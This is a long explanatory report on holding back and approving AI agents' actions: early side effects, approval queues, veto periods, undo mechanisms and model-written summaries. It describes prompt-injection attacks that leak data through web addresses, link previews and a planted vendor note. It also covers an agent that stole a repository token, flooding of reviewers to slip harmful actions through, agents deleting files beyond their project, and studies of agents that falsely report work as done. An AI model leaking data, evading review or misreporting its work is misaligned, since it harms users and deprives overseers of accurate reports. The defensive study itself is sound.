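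There is much less evidence on errors, and the figures above cover spending, orders and opinions but not wrong purchases. Inc. Russia mentions outdated offers, missing stock and mistakes in fulfilling orders, but gives no numbers. ETV Bharat notes that fraud filters may decline genuine purchases by agents, and CIOL notes that approving a payment in ChatGPT Wallet doesn't mean the shop has accepted the order. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* also has the merchant confirm the order in a separate message. The employee who approved the printers should therefore wait for the supplier's confirmation before telling anyone that they are on their way. To measure how well agents buy, a payment company could compare how often customers return or dispute agents' purchases with how often they return or dispute ordinary purchases of the same goods. It could report separately the purchases that a person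 approved as a finished order and those that an agent made under pre-signed limits.

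## Effects that happen before anyone approves

A draft can have effects before anyone approves it, just as a shop can reserve the items in a customer's basket before the customer pays. An agent prepares an action through smaller actions, and some of these reach other people. If the employee at the small firm rejects all three drafts in the morning, the 4,200 euros stay in the account and the old parser keeps running. But the supplier may already know that someone opened the email, and colleagues may have received a notice about a pull request that the employee has just closed.

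The accounts agent could cause early effects in five ways:

| Cause | What the agent does | What remains after the employee deletes the draft | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opens a link or loads an image in the supplier's email | An entry in someone else's log | Limits on network access |
| Storing | Uploads a statement so that the reply can link to it | The file, and a link that works | Uploading only at the commit |
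| Displaying | Posts the reply in a chat for approval, and the chat program fetches a link in it | Whatever the link disclosed | Switching link previews off |
| Automation | Opens a pull request, which starts tests and notifies colleagues | Code that has run and emails that have arrived | Approval before tests run, tests without passwords |
| Reservations | Has a shop hold 30 printers | The hold, until it expires or someone cancels it | Reserving after approval, or short free holds |

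### Reading

Loading a web page sends its full address to whoever runs the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how attackers can use prompt injection to make the model request an address on their site that contains private data, such as the title of a document. The attackers then read the data in their site's log. The request may happen in the background, for instance when the software loads an image, so the user may never notice. Someone who reviews the agent's reply later might find nothing wrong with it.

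Before an agent loads a web address, OpenAI checks the exact address against an index of public pages, which a separate crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler has already found the address, it is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, and the agent may load it. Otherwise the agent has to try a different site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to load the address. According to OpenAI, a list of trusted sites doesn't solve the problem, because trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list sets off so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

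This rule should also catch many links that change something when opened, such as those that cancel a subscription or confirm an appointment. These links usually contain a code for one recipient, so a public crawler wouldn't have seen them. But a genuine supplier's invoice download link often contains one too, so it can trigger the same warning, and when an agent works at night, nobody is there to answer it.

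Reading an email can also alert the sender. Many messages link to a picture instead of including it, and when a mail program fetches the picture, the sender learns that someone has opened the message. Some senders also request a read receipt. An agent that takes only the text from the mailbox should trigger neither the fetch nor the receipt, but if it marks the message as read, the employee may overlook it.

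Blocking network access is a broader protection. By default, the firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent allows access only to GitHub's own hosts and a list of sites for downloading software components. If the agent tries another address, GitHub blocks the attempt and adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. The reviewer therefore sees blocked attempts on the same page as the diff, but the warning doesn't list requests that got through. GitHub acknowledges that the firewall covers only programs the agent starts through its command line, not Model Context Protocol servers or the steps that set up the agent's environment, and that a sophisticated attack may get around it.

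Cursor's cloud agent has internet access unless the customer restricts it, and it runs every terminal command without asking for approval. Cursor warns that an attacker could trick the agent into uploading code to a malicious site.

### Storing

Usually only the owner of a personal mailbox sees its drafts, but any colleague with access to a shared mailbox, such as a firm's accounts address, can read an agent's draft reply promising a supplier payment today. The colleague may repeat the promise to the supplier on the phone, or send the draft.

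If the reply links to a statement of account, the agent has to put the file online before the link will work. The link looks the same in the draft whether or not the file is already there, and deleting the draft leaves the file in place. It would be safer to keep the file on the firm's own machine and have the program that sends the reply upload the file just before sending.

Code raises the same problem. Copilot uploads its work to a branch before anyone reviews it, and in a public repository anyone can read the branch. If the parser fix contained a password, rejecting the pull request would not make the password secret again. Similarly, other participants had already read the method in pull request 287 when OpenAI closed it.

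GitHub's Agentic Workflows hold back an agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a setting that stops the workflow from making those changes at all. The agent still completes its analysis, and the run summary shows the issues or pull requests it would have created. A firm can apply the setting to pull requests only and let the agent's other output go ahead. GitHub intends the setting for testing a workflow before it has any real effect.

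### Displaying

Chat programs such as Slack and Discord show a title and a picture under a link, which they get by fetching the page as soon as someone posts the message. Willison (2024) reports Johann Rehberger's finding that these previews can leak private data that a chatbot can read. If planted text leads the chatbot to post a link with private data in its address, fetching the preview sends the data to whoever runs the site. Rehberger's post on Embrace The Red, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, includes the log entry that Slack left on his server when it fetched a test link.

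PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found the same weakness in OpenClaw, an agent people can talk to through messaging apps. With the default Telegram settings, data could leave as soon as the agent's message arrived. Without link previews, the user would normally have to click the link first.

Chat is a convenient place to ask for approval, but posting a draft there can leak data before anyone approves it. Suppose the accounts agent posts its draft reply in Slack and asks whether to send it. Slack may fetch any link in the draft before the employee reads it. If it does, the employee can still reject the reply, but any data in the link has already leaked. Slack's servers make the request, so a firewall around the agent doesn't stop it.

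An app that posts to Slack can turn off link previews for its own messages, and OpenClaw has a setting that does the same for Telegram. PromptArmor reports that its test site stopped receiving data once previews were off. It would like chat companies to offer the setting for individual channels, so that a firm could reserve some for agents.

### Automation

A new branch or pull request often triggers other programs, which may run the project's tests or build a preview site, a working copy of a website with the proposed change. On GitLab, an agent's comment, new issue or file edit takes effect at once. According to GitLab, notifications go out, connected programs receive a signal and the audit log records the event, with no built-in undo. Someone who later rejects the change cannot recall the notification emails.

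Automated tests can do more damage, because they run the proposed code. InfoQ (2026) reports a campaign in late February 2026 by a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The account ran its own code in five of the seven repositories it targeted. One was awesome-go, a project with more than 140,000 stars, where a workflow ran code from strangers' pull requests. The attacker refined a change over 18 hours until it captured the repository's access token. The token let the attacker upload code and merge pull requests before the proposed change had been accepted.

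GitHub requires a person to approve workflow runs on Copilot's changes, which protects against this kind of attack. GitHub lets administrators turn this requirement off because waiting for a click delays the test results (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). The delay is a real drawback, but Copilot can still test its code in its own environment in the meantime.

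The requirement also stops chains in which a pull request from one Copilot automation triggers another automation. GitHub says the workflows on that pull request can't run as part of the chain because they wait for a person.

A project can also keep its real passwords away from tests. The firm can test its invoice parser with twenty old invoices and no bank login. The invoices are confidential, so the tests should also run without internet access. A test that has to make a payment can use the practice account that many payment companies offer.

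The reviewer can usually see which tests have run, but it is harder to find out who received a notification or opened the preview site.

### Reservations

*Atomix* gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car for a holiday and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the agent has to cancel the rest. The flight hold is refundable, but the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email.

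Reservations also affect people outside the transaction. While a shop holds the last 30 printers for the firm, another customer can't buy them. A provisional entry in the employee's diary keeps a colleague from booking Thursday at three. If the entry includes an invitation, the guests receive it before the employee has agreed to meet.

Reserving items before approval can still be useful, because otherwise the reviewer may approve an order for printers that have sold out. In Try-Confirm-Cancel, an older method for combining several services, each service first reserves what the customer wants, and the customer then confirms or cancels. This works well if the hold is free and expires by itself, but the service has to offer holds.

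The payment schemes described earlier avoid holds on the user's card during preparation, because the shop gets no payment token until the user approves the purchase or signs limits for it. For other reservations, the draft should state what the agent has reserved, when the hold expires and what cancelling costs. Otherwise, an employee who sees a finished hotel booking would have no reason to suspect that rejecting it costs 60 euros.

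### Isolated copies of files

Most of an agent's early effects on its own computer are changes to files, and software can hold these back almost completely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) first examines what goes wrong without such protection, using 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, an agent had caused harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Forty-two percent of these involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In 68 percent of the reports that gave the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Where reports said whether the user could recover, 40 percent of the losses were wholly or partly permanent. People mostly report spectacular failures, so the figures don't show how often agents misuse files.

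One remedy is YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's real files. The agent sees an ordinary disk, but YoloFS writes every change to a separate store. After each command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the command did something unexpected, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. At the end, the user sees the net changes and commits or discards them, which the agent cannot do. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned attempts, so the user can look up what the agent tried and reversed.

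Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program for tidying up code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as part of the task. For example, it accepted a deployment script copying the source folder to a new place and then deleting the original.

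YoloFS kept the changes staged in all 11 projects, so a user could still have rejected the last three. But a program answered the permission dialogs and no person reviewed the results, so the test doesn't show whether a user would have noticed what the agent had accepted. On 112 routine file tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99 percent) as without it (98 percent), and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

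YoloFS covers only files. If a staged program sends an email or calls a web service, discarding the session restores the disk but does not undo the email or the call.

### Holding and reversing other effects

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to actions that have effects outside the computer. It keeps file changes in a separate copy too, and puts outgoing messages and similar actions in an outbox. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the whole task and either releases everything or discards it.

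Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. In one example, an agent investigates a system failure, reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a Slack message for colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may carry the key to people who shouldn't have it. A filter that searches the message for the key would miss it if the key appeared there in another form. Cordon records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the message back to the log and hold the message.

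Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained this kind of risk. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Imitations of existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers wrote both the workflows and the rules that Cordon enforces, so the perfect score mainly shows that the mechanism works as designed. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

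An outbox works best for actions whose result the agent doesn't need. The agent can carry on after Cordon puts a Slack message in the outbox, but it can't plan a trip around a flight it hasn't reserved. For this reason, *Atomix* sorts actions by whether it can reverse them. It makes reservations immediately, so the agent has real confirmations to work with, and cancels them in reverse order if the task fails. It holds emails in a queue and tells the agent only that they are queued. The developers accept that airlines and hotels see the reservations before anyone has committed to the trip.

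In one test, GPT-4.1 worked on simulated shop tasks in which each tool call had a 30 percent chance of failing, a much higher rate than the developers would expect in practice. With *Atomix*, 17 of 30 tasks succeeded without leftovers such as duplicate orders. Replaying the work from a saved checkpoint did so on 16 tasks, and six other methods on between none and two.

*Atomix* depends on each tool being put in the right class. When the developers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of 500 messages that should have been held back were sent. *Atomix* also can't release two irreversible actions as a unit. If the first takes effect and the second keeps failing, it records which one took effect and leaves the rest to a person.

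*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's task as a unit that either commits or has its intermediate effects rolled back or compensated, so that "no invalid side effects remain". That is a reasonable aim for databases and files, but too much to promise for effects on other people. *Atomix* more realistically labels some failed tasks "leaked" or "unresolved" and reports them to the operator.

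### What someone has already read

A second action can restore a file, release a hotel room or refund a charge, but it can't make someone forget what they have read. As Zhong and colleagues write, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". The owner can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but the firm can't do this with its customer list or the highest price it is willing to pay for printers.

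YoloFS lets the agent change project files freely, because the changes stay staged, but stops the agent before it opens a file in a location the user hasn't yet decided about. The user then allows or refuses access to that location, once or permanently. The final review lists these decisions and any blocked attempts next to the changed files, so the user can see what a command tried to read as well as what it changed.

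YoloFS asks for access through an inline permission prompt and denies access if nobody answers, and at night nobody is there to answer. If the accounts agent needs last year's bank statements to look for a duplicate payment, the employee has to allow this the evening before. Otherwise, the payment order will be waiting in the morning without that check.

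## Waiting time and the queue of pending actions

If the accounts agent finishes its three drafts at two in the morning, they wait seven hours for the employee. This wait is the approval latency, the time between an agent staging an action and a person deciding on it. The drafts sit in the pending-action queue, the list of staged actions waiting for a decision. Prices, email conversations and code can change during the wait, and a long queue leaves the employee less time for each item.

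### How an agent can stop for days

An agent's program can shut down while it waits for the reviewer. It first saves its state (what the agent has done and where it stopped), adds an entry to the queue and notifies the reviewer. When the reviewer decides, the software loads the saved state and continues.

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the software hosting company Cloudflare, gives the example of a workflow for approving expense claims. The workflow checks that the amount is above zero, reports that it is waiting and pauses. It could stay paused for months without the agent running, but the example sets a limit of seven days. The agent adds the claim to a list of pending approvals, which the firm can display on a page with Approve and Reject buttons. If nobody has decided after four hours, the agent sends a reminder, and after 24 hours it escalates the claim to a manager. Once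 someone approves, the workflow processes the claim. The agent can also record each decision in a table with the person's name, the time and a reason.

The example leaves notifications and approver identity to the developer. The reminder and the escalation only write a line to a log, and the Approve button records every approver as "admin". If a firm copied the code unchanged, nobody would be notified about pending actions, and the table wouldn't show who approved each one.

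LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, builds an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. A node can pause the run at any point. LangGraph then saves the state and waits indefinitely until a program supplies the decision and the ID of the saved run. The run resumes from the beginning of that node, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code reserved 30 printers, the agent now holds 60. LangChain tells developers to put actions like this after the pause or make them harmless to repeat.

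Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools, avoids this repetition. According to *How Code Mode works*, the software aborts the program when it reaches a call that needs approval, and records the call and its inputs. After approval, it reruns the program from the top but returns the recorded results of earlier calls instead of repeating them, so the shop gets only one reservation.

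If the recorded results include a price of 140 euros read on Monday and the employee approves on Thursday, the program still uses 140 euros. LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock and policies again after a long pause. Code Mode allows this for read-only calls that the developer has marked. If the new price changes the order, the run ends with an error, because every call must have the same inputs as before. The agent then has to start over, but it can't place an order that differs from the one the employee approved.

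The agent's own software can also change during the wait. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the approval guide for its agent toolkit, recommends storing a version number with the saved state and keeping the old version of the toolkit installed next to the new one. Otherwise, an agent paused before an upgrade may not resume properly after it. OpenAI also warns developers not to put secrets in the part of the state that holds the application's own data, because they would stay in storage for as long as the action waits.

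### How long actions wait

Under Little's law, from queueing theory, the average number of actions waiting equals the rate at which they arrive times their average wait. If agents stage 12 actions an hour and each waits five hours, the queue holds 60 on average. The law holds whatever order the reviewer takes the actions in, provided the queue doesn't keep growing. A manager can also estimate the average wait by dividing the average queue length by the arrival rate.

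Predicting the wait from the reviewer's speed takes stronger assumptions. In the simplest model, one reviewer works without breaks, actions arrive at random times and reviews vary randomly in length. The average time from staging to decision, including the review itself, is then:

average time = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − arrivals per hour)

For a reviewer who can do 30 reviews an hour, this gives:

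| Arrivals per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |

Increasing arrivals from 24 to 29 an hour makes the wait six times as long. At 29, the reviewer can finish only one more action an hour than comes in, so a backlog from a busy spell takes a long time to clear. At 30 or more, the queue would grow without limit.

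Less variation in review times would help. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average time at 29 arrivals would fall to about half an hour. Adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue would cut it to under three minutes.

Most people don't sit at a queue all day, though. Suppose the employee reviews only at 9:00 and 17:00, and actions arrive evenly around the clock. A third arrive during the eight hours between the two sessions and wait four hours on average. The other two-thirds arrive during the 16 hours overnight and wait eight hours on average. The overall average is 6 hours 40 minutes, even if reviews take no time. Adding a session at 13:00 would only reduce it to six hours, because most of the waiting happens overnight. With the original two sessions and weekends off, the average rises to about 16 hours.

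The delay is worse for a task that needs several decisions in a row. If the employee reviews the queue at 9:00 and 17:00 and decides on the first action on Monday morning, the second waits until 17:00 and the third until Tuesday morning. A task that takes the agent a few minutes then takes a whole day. Staging all three actions for one review avoids this, but the agent has to prepare the later ones before it knows what happened to the first.

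### How much one reviewer can handle

The model assumes that the reviewer takes as long as each action needs. In practice, a reviewer with a long queue can review each action less carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors are costly, states the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available.

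Suppose agents at the small firm stage 60 actions a day, a proper check takes five minutes, and the employee has two hours for checking. Checking everything properly would take five hours, so the employee has time for only 40 percent of the actions. Either the other 36 go unreviewed or each action gets two minutes. If each gets two minutes, the queue empties on time and the average wait looks healthy, so a firm that measures only approval latency would not notice that the checks are too short.

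*Flow-by-Flow* argues that such a shortfall tends to last because people remain responsible for errors, hiring and training can't keep up with the growth in AI output, and nothing ties the number of submissions to what reviewers can check.

Small differences between agents can have a large effect on the queue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. Suppose each system handled 75 tasks an hour and sent that share to a reviewer who can review 30 an hour. By the formula above, the average time to a decision would be about 100 minutes for the first system and eight minutes for the second.

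*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer, level of risk and period. To see whether reviewers are near the limit, a firm would track how old the items in the queue are, how many approvals reviewers give per hour, how long they spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. If the load exceeds the limit, the firm has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The report doesn't suggest a number, so each firm would have to find its own, for example by testing how many known mistakes its reviewers catch at different loads.

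Pausing an agent helps if it creates its own work, as a coding agent does when it looks for things to improve. But suppliers send invoices whether or not the accounts agent is running, so pausing it only moves the backlog from the queue to the inbox.

A firm can also send fewer actions to people. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for those that are irreversible, unusual or visible outside the firm. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, warns against letting a language model decide which actions are low-risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent. Text planted in a supplier's email could persuade such a model to classify a payment as routine. AWS recommends that fixed rules decide, with a model's opinion as an optional extra.

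An attacker can also exploit the queue by triggering hundreds of harmless requests and hiding a harmful one among them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second will let more harm through because a tired reviewer keeps clicking Approve. It reports that a guard that accounts for the reviewer's workload resisted this kind of flooding.

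### Drafts that go out of date

Drafts that were correct when the accounts agent wrote them at two in the morning may be wrong by nine, for example because the supplier has withdrawn the invoice in a later message or a colleague has paid it. Similarly, a coding agent's fix to a parser may be out of date if another programmer has since rewritten that part of the code. A final check just before the commit, as in EffectMatch, catches such changes only if the software is set up to look in the places where they appear.

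An expiry date is a cruder protection that needs no such knowledge. It works well for facts with a known lifetime, such as a price quote valid until Friday. A draft that depends on several facts should expire when the first of them does. In Code Mode, a maintenance job can mark old paused runs as rejected, and a late click on Approve can't revive them. The developer has to schedule this job, or the runs stay in the queue indefinitely. Expiry doesn't undo earlier steps, so any printers the agent has reserved stay reserved.

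In 2026, GitLab proposed staging all of an agent's changes and warning the reviewer if any conflict with newer work. In its example, an agent's run ends with the notice "review 3 proposed changes". The changes are a comment on one issue (a bug report or task), a new issue and an edit to a code file. If someone has commented on the first issue or updated the code since the run, the platform would detect this when the changes are committed and show the reviewer a conflict, much as it does when two programmers change the same lines.

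While an agent's draft waits for review, software can detect conflicting code changes by comparing lines. This comparison would miss a new comment such as "I fixed this yesterday", which makes the draft pointless without overlapping with it. To catch such comments, the platform would have to warn about every new one, and on a busy issue most of these warnings would be irrelevant. The reviewer still needs to read what has changed.

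Resolving a conflict can also produce a version nobody has reviewed. GitLab's AI can now resolve a merge conflict when a user asks. It edits the files, adds the result to the proposed change and posts a summary. A person who had already read the change has to read the new version before merging it.

### Partial approval and dependent actions

The employee may want to approve the reply and the parser fix but leave the payment until a colleague returns. OpenAI's toolkit lets a reviewer decide on only some of the pending actions. The run carries out the approved ones, then pauses again for the rest. In this case, the reply promising payment goes out while the payment is still in the queue.

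GitLab's proposal would have the platform record which changes depend on others. For example, if the agent opens a new issue and then refers to it in a comment, rejecting the issue could invalidate the comment. The platform can detect this dependency because the comment contains the issue's number. The reply to the supplier mentions money but contains no such link to the payment order. The agent could declare the connection when it stages the drafts, but it might fail to do so. The employee is safer if the software shows the two drafts together and requires a single decision on both, or sends the reply only after the payment has gone through.

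GitLab also wants approved changes to take effect together, so that if one fails, the platform reverses the others. This is realistic inside GitLab, which controls all the data, but not for a reply that has left the building. (The proposal's author credits an AI with the list of engineering work that all this would need, so the list is probably a starting point and not a considered estimate.)

Long chains of undecided drafts also waste work. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of an agent's drafts without changes and each decision is independent. If the agent bases a fifth draft on four undecided ones, the chance that reviewers will approve all four unchanged is only 66 percent. This may be fine for drafts that are quick to produce, since the agent can write new ones. The waste matters more if a reviewer has already spent ten minutes on the fifth draft when a colleague rejects the first.

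GitLab doesn't seem to have built the proposal. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a different control, which the company released in beta in June 2026. Administrators set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". Before using an "Always Ask" tool, the agent stops and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action and buttons to approve or reject it. This is the kind of inline permission prompt that the proposal was meant to replace. In July, GitLab (2026) announced that users who build their own agent workflows can add human checkpoints at sensitive steps. The release notes for version 19.3, from August, don't mention staged changes or a page for reviewing them.

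### When nobody answers

AWS lists approval steps without a time limit or an escalation path among the common mistakes, because the agent stalls while the reviewer is away. In one AWS setup, a workflow issues a token that identifies the paused step, then stops. Once the reviewer decides, the approval program returns the token with a yes or a no. If no answer arrives in time, the workflow notifies a second reviewer, escalates to management or falls back on a safe default, which AWS says is typically to block the action.

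AWS also recommends saving the evidence for the decision before notifying the reviewer. For people who can't log in to the approval system, it suggests links that soon expire. A reviewer who opens the notification the next morning may find the link no longer works, so the firm should make the link last at least as long as the request.

Blocking an action when nobody answers is safe only if a delay does little harm. The small firm might owe a late fee on an unpaid invoice, which is far better than paying a fraudster. But suppose an agent notices at night that a stranger has logged in with an employee's password and proposes to lock the account. If the system blocks this action because nobody answered, the stranger stays logged in until morning.

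GitLab's *Approval Human In The Loop Node (HITL)*, the plan behind its checkpoints, would let the firm choose what happens when nobody responds within the time limit. By default, the workflow would end. It could also ask a different group, run a step that the firm has defined, or continue as if someone had approved. GitLab lists these options as additions to make after the first version. For waits of several days, it plans to end the workflow after the request and start a new one when the person responds, so that nothing has to run in between.

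### Veto periods

Continuing as if someone had approved turns the approval into a veto. The system announces an action, waits for a fixed period and carries it out unless someone objects. The commit point is then the end of the period, and no one has to click. (The short hold that many mail programs place on a sent message works the same way.)

If nobody objects, the employee may have agreed, been ill or never received the notice, and the software can't distinguish these cases. The veto period therefore has to be long enough that someone would normally have checked the queue. For an employee who checks it at 9:00 and 17:00, this means at least 16 hours on weekdays and 64 hours from Friday afternoon to Monday morning. Public holidays require a longer period, and an attacker who knows the firm's calendar could time a request for Christmas. The system also needs to confirm that the notice arrived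 and check the facts again when the period ends, because a draft goes out of date during a veto period too.

Overload is more dangerous with a veto period than with an approval queue. If agents stage 60 actions and the employee has time to review 24, an approval queue holds back the other 36, at least until the employee starts to hurry. With a veto period, all 36 go out unread. A veto period is therefore safe only for actions where the firm could fix mistakes cheaply, and only while people can read all the notices.

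### Acting at once, with undo

The agent can also act immediately and let a person reverse the action later, which removes the wait. This is safe if the reversal restores everything that matters, nobody relies on the result in the meantime, and someone checks for mistakes while the action can still be reversed.

Rolling back a run in Cloudflare's Code Mode may undo only some of its changes. Developers can supply a function that reverses a tool's action. *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* gives the example of a tool that creates a note and a function that deletes it. During a rollback, the software goes through the completed calls in reverse order, reverses those that have such a function, and skips the rest. If one reversal fails, it reports the failure and tries the others. The run counts as "rolled back" as soon as one call has been reversed, even if other changes remain in place.

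Even a successful reversal can do damage. In the example, the function deletes the note by its ID without checking whether anyone has edited it. If a colleague has since added a phone number to the note, the number disappears too. The longer people wait before undoing an action, the more likely this becomes.

For the small firm, a sensible division might look like this:

| Action | Arrangement | Reason |
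|---|---|---|
| File the supplier's invoice in a folder | Act at once, with undo | Moving the file back restores everything |
| Lock an account after a suspicious login | Act at once, with undo | An unnecessary lock costs an employee some time, while a delay could cost much more |
| Correct a spelling mistake in the parser's documentation | Veto period of a few days | Nobody needs the change urgently, and a colleague can restore the old text |
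| Merge the parser fix | Approval | Misread invoices could lead to wrong payments before anyone notices |
| Send the reply to the supplier | Approval | The supplier can't unread it |
| Pay the 4,200 euros | Approval | Only the supplier can return the money |

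## Model-written summaries and what reviewers can tell from them

The reply, the payment and the parser fix all need the employee's approval, and the employee decides from whatever the approval page displays. For the payment, the page could show three different things:

| What the page shows | Where it comes from | What the employee might read |
|---|---|---|
| The payload | The order that will go to the bank | Payee, account number, 4,200 euros, today's date |
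| The agent's summary | The model that prepared the order | "Pays the overdue printer invoice. Bank details verified." |
| A description built from records | Separate software that logs the agent's tool calls | "The agent copied the account number from the attached invoice." |

Only the payload determines what will happen. But it can run to thousands of lines of code and contain things the screen doesn't display, and it doesn't show where the agent got details such as an account number. A summary is quick to read, but the model that writes it may be the one that made a mistake. A description built from software records doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own work, though it covers only what the software recorded.

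### How a summary can be wrong

An agent can leave out something that matters. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and used an estimate, which only three people noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents have their own prices, and two people noticed this.

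An agent can also misread its own results. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that ran a code style checker but kept only the line of output with the number of files checked. It then reported "All clean," although that line appears whether or not the checker finds problems. A later check found one.

A third party can manipulate the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. If the agent also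 writes the summary the reviewer reads, the planted text can influence that too.

### How often agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues drew 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the log of what the agent had done. They found that 162 reports (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more. They didn't count claims that the log couldn't settle, so the true share may be higher. The conversations come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and results may differ for company projects.

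Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Sixty-nine percent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to a different branch from the pull request's. In another, the agent uploaded a fix and reported the service "deployed and healthy", although the health check had covered the previous version. A reviewer who spot-checked either report could have confirmed that the tests had passed or that the service was running, and still have believed the false part.

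Agents' reports of failure seem more reliable than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record. Nine reports were unsupported, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. So if an agent writes "I could not find an earlier payment to this supplier", it probably didn't find one, though a payment may still exist.

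*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, it reports that 76 percent of failures came with a claim of success. Language models that judged the runs were also misled, because they took confident closing words as evidence of completion. A second model that reads only the first one's summary therefore adds little protection.

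*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 23 percent of these, the agent had misreported its own work. This share grew over time, while the overall rate of objections fell. The method counts only objections, so it misses every false report the developer believed.

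A model with access to the log does better. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log, guided by the kinds of error they had found. They tested it on 2,356 claims. Judging by the published error rates, about a fifth of these were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model the same log and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The people who labelled the claims also designed the detector, so it may share some of their errors.

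### Descriptions of pull requests

Coding agents usually write the titles and descriptions of their own pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions with code in 23,247 closed pull requests from the AIDev collection, which ends in August 2025. It scores each pull request using three rough signals: whether the length of the description fits the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentions are among those changed, and whether its wording fits the kind of task.

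By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7 percent) had a serious mismatch. The rate was 8.7 percent for Copilot, 4.5 percent for Cursor and below 1 percent for Claude Code, Codex and Devin. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the score found only 55 percent of the mismatches, and 74 percent of the pull requests it flagged had a real mismatch, so the 1.7 percent figure is probably too low.

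This figure is also far below the 37 percent that Yang and colleagues found, mainly because the two studies measured different things. The score compares sizes, file types and wording. If an agent edits the invoice parser and writes "Fixes the date bug", the description will score well even if the parser still misreads dates. Yang and colleagues would have looked in the log for evidence that the fix worked.

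Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by hand. In 45 percent, the description claimed changes that the code didn't contain. In 22 percent, it left out significant changes, and in 19 percent it was generic or unfinished text. An omission can do more damage than claiming a change that isn't there, because merging the pull request also merges whatever the description left out.

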